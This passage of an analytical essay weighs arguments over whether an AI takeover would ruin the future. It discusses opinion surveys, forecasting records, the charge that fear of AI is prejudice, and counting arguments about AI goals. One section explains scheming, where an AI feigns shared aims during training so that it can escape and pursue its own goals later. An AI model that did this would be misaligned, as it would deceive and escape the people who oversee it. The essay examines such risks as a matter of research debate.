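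A more recent survey gives the ignorance charge some support. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI would cause extinction, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physicist. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and compared the answers of the 89 who completed both surveys (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Participants chose a range for the probability of extinction or disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

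After the talk, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The talk therefore had the most effect on the people who knew least. But the experts had probably heard the arguments already, so they had less reason to change their minds. Two people are also too few to show a trend. Before the talk, people who knew more were neither more nor less worried than the rest. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the study's authors had just tried to persuade them.

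Other experts are also worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks from AI more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. But the experts thought finance and national security were among the most vulnerable sectors, and a catastrophe in either could happen without an AI takeover.

All these estimates depend heavily on how researchers word the question. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to roughly one in 15 million.

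The surveys also measure how likely people think extinction or loss of control is, whereas the claim about value assumes that an AI has already taken control. Someone who shared Sutton's view that machines will inevitably succeed us could put the chance of disempowerment at 90% and be proud of that outcome, while someone else could be certain that a takeover would ruin the universe but give it only one chance in a thousand of happening. Experience of building AI may help people judge what goals training produces, but it helps much less in judging how much a universe without friendship would be worth.

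### What the forecasters' record can settle

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

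Some people who worry about AI have predicted its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, more than a 10% chance if AI reached a high level. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. It would be hard to argue that their worry came from not understanding the technology.

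But none of this shows that the people who worry are right. Across all 38 questions, which included weapons and green technology, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. And a person could predict the speed of AI progress perfectly without knowing what goals a superintelligence would have. Faster progress makes it more likely that someone will build one soon, but it does not make the future after a takeover any worse.

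### Whether the fear is distrust of strangers

Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are mostly reacting to how different it is. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls this "othering", which means singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination because its members seem dangerously different. Most people now say they disapprove of treating other humans, and even other animals, this way, but Hanson observes that it is becoming respectable to do it to AIs.

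He may be right about the psychology. People have long invented reasons to fear outsiders, and someone already uneasy about AI might accept a weak argument that justified the feeling. But rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it is a mistake, known as the *genetic fallacy*. For example, a man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child may still be right that the dog in front of him has rabies.

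The origin of a belief does matter when we have little else to go on. Imagine a villager who accuses a travelling merchant of using false weights. One merchant in ten cheats. If the villager accuses 95% of cheats but also 90% of honest merchants, his accusation raises the chance that this one is a cheat only from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5%.

If the prejudiced man accused only 5% of honest merchants, the same accusation would raise the probability that this merchant cheats to 68%. His prejudice makes his accusation nearly useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the merchant is honest. Anyone who wants to know can check the merchant's weights against another set.

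A dislike of machines could bias some parts of the case for a worthless future, but not all of it. The proof that a thorough maximiser will drive whatever its goal leaves out to the lowest possible level doesn't depend on how anyone feels about machines. But estimates of how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans, or how likely its civilisation is to contain good lives, rest largely on judgement. These estimates are worth checking, because a person who dislikes strange minds might set them too low without noticing.

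One way to test whether people fear a misaligned AI because it is strange is to imagine a less strange one. Christiano's automated PepsiCo pursues only profit, a goal everyone understands, and the thought of it filling the galaxies is no more comforting. Another way is to keep the strangeness and remove the bad goal. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose lives no human could understand, so he probably doesn't object to strangeness itself. He could still be biased about how likely such a galaxy is.

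The comparison with prejudice among humans also assumes that AIs have rich and decent inner lives, which nobody has established. Campaigners against slavery could show that the supposed differences between Africans and their readers were false. If AIs turned out to have such inner lives, much of the distrust of them would look just as unfair, but calling that distrust othering is not evidence that they do.

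### From not knowing to expecting the worst

The most serious form of the charge is about a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the version about our survival. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless we have good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect the AI to want something fatal to us. One can argue in the same way that the future would be worthless, since very few of the things an AI could want would fill the universe with anything good.

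It is sometimes reasonable to draw confidence from ignorance. Nobody knows which numbers will win next week's lottery, but someone with one ticket can be almost certain of losing, because we know the machine mixes the balls thoroughly enough to make every combination equally likely. Nobody knows anything comparable about how training gives an AI its goals.

Without that knowledge, the answer depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two metres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than one metre. But a cube with one-metre sides has a volume of one cubic metre, and the largest has eight, so if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of the cubes are that small. Our ignorance is the same in both cases and gives us no reason to choose one assumption over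 the other.

Goals raise the same problem. Suppose people can describe 100,000 goals for an AI, of which ten would lead to a valuable future. Suppose also that only 1,000 of the goals would score well in training, including all ten good ones. Training may not be equally likely to produce each of these. If it is w times as likely to produce any given good goal as any given bad one, the chance of a good goal is

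10w / (10w + 990).

| Which goals one counts | Chance of a good goal |
|---|---|
| All describable goals, equally likely | 0.01% |
| Goals that score well in training, equally likely | 1% |
| The same, with each good goal 10 times as likely | 9% |
| The same, with each good goal 100 times as likely | 50% |
| The same, with each good goal 1,000 times as likely | 91% |

Every row has ten good goals, so the resulting chance ranges from almost zero to very high because of assumptions about training, which counting goals cannot settle. Evidence from current models bears on w, but it is mixed and may not apply to a superintelligence. Even if w were high for AIs in general, it might not be high for those that take over, since AIs with bad goals may be more likely to try.

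### Belrose and Pope's criticism, and the replies

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a narrower argument of this kind, about *scheming*. An AI schemes if it pretends to share our aims during training so that it can escape and pursue its own later. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith had considered the argument that training has more ways to produce a schemer than a non-schemer, because schemers could have many different goals, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have benign ones.

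Belrose and Pope answer that similar reasoning would show that AI systems can't learn anything useful. The great majority of possible neural networks that give the right answers on a set of training examples would give nonsense on new ones, but trained networks usually do well on new examples. We can therefore learn very little about which networks training will find by counting the possible ones.

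Some readers replied that networks often did fail by memorising their examples, until engineers found methods that prevented it. Until then, the count would have been a fair warning. Nobody yet knows which methods reliably prevent scheming, and if the AI is powerful enough, people might get only one chance to find out. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously but not to be nearly certain of it, because the history of neural networks also shows that training can find solutions that are very rare among the possible ones.

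Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't treat every goal as equally likely. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Critics still consider this weak evidence. It seems reasonable to allow for the possibility on these grounds, but giving it real weight is a much weaker position than the confidence that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

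Even if Belrose and Pope are right about scheming, the argument about value could survive, because an AI might be completely open about wanting a universe of tidy code and take over anyway. But the argument would need support from something other than the number of possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a comparison with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their book, objects that they rely on such analogies and offer no theory that data could disprove. That is a fair criticism of their confidence. The example of sucralose shows that a trained or evolved desire can lead somewhere unexpected, but not how often it does, or how far. Hanson's objection about our descendants raises the same difficulty, because an argument based only on the number of possible minds would count against them too.

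### When reassurance comes from ignorance

People can also feel safe because they know too little. Someone who asks why such an intelligent machine would want paperclips may be imagining an intelligent human, who would find paperclips dull. Myers and Everett's participants, who expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral, probably assumed that the rest of its mind would be like the minds they knew.

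People can trust an AI as uncritically as they can fear one. Companies train chatbots to be pleasant, so a chatbot would probably seem kind whether or not its goals were good, which makes its manner weak evidence about its goals. Kestin and Soares also point out that AI researchers' choice of career might bias them towards low estimates of the danger, since people may avoid a field they think could kill everyone.

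Optimists have their own counting argument. Every being we have met that can write a novel or plan a war has been human, and most humans would not exterminate everyone if they could, so optimists infer that most highly intelligent beings are fairly decent. This argument counts only one species, whose members have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. Humans are a useful guide to an AI only if training makes the AI resemble us in the right ways, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

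Admitting that we may have failed to imagine the right kinds of mind should make both sides less confident. Suppose a pessimist gives a 99% chance that a takeover would destroy most of the future's value, and an optimist gives 1%. Each then accepts a 30% chance that their reasoning is worthless, in which case they would say 50%. The pessimist's estimate falls to

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 84%,

and the optimist's rises to about 16%. They still disagree sharply, and even the 50% is not neutral. It comes from dividing all possible futures into two groups and treating the groups as equally likely, which is another way of counting.
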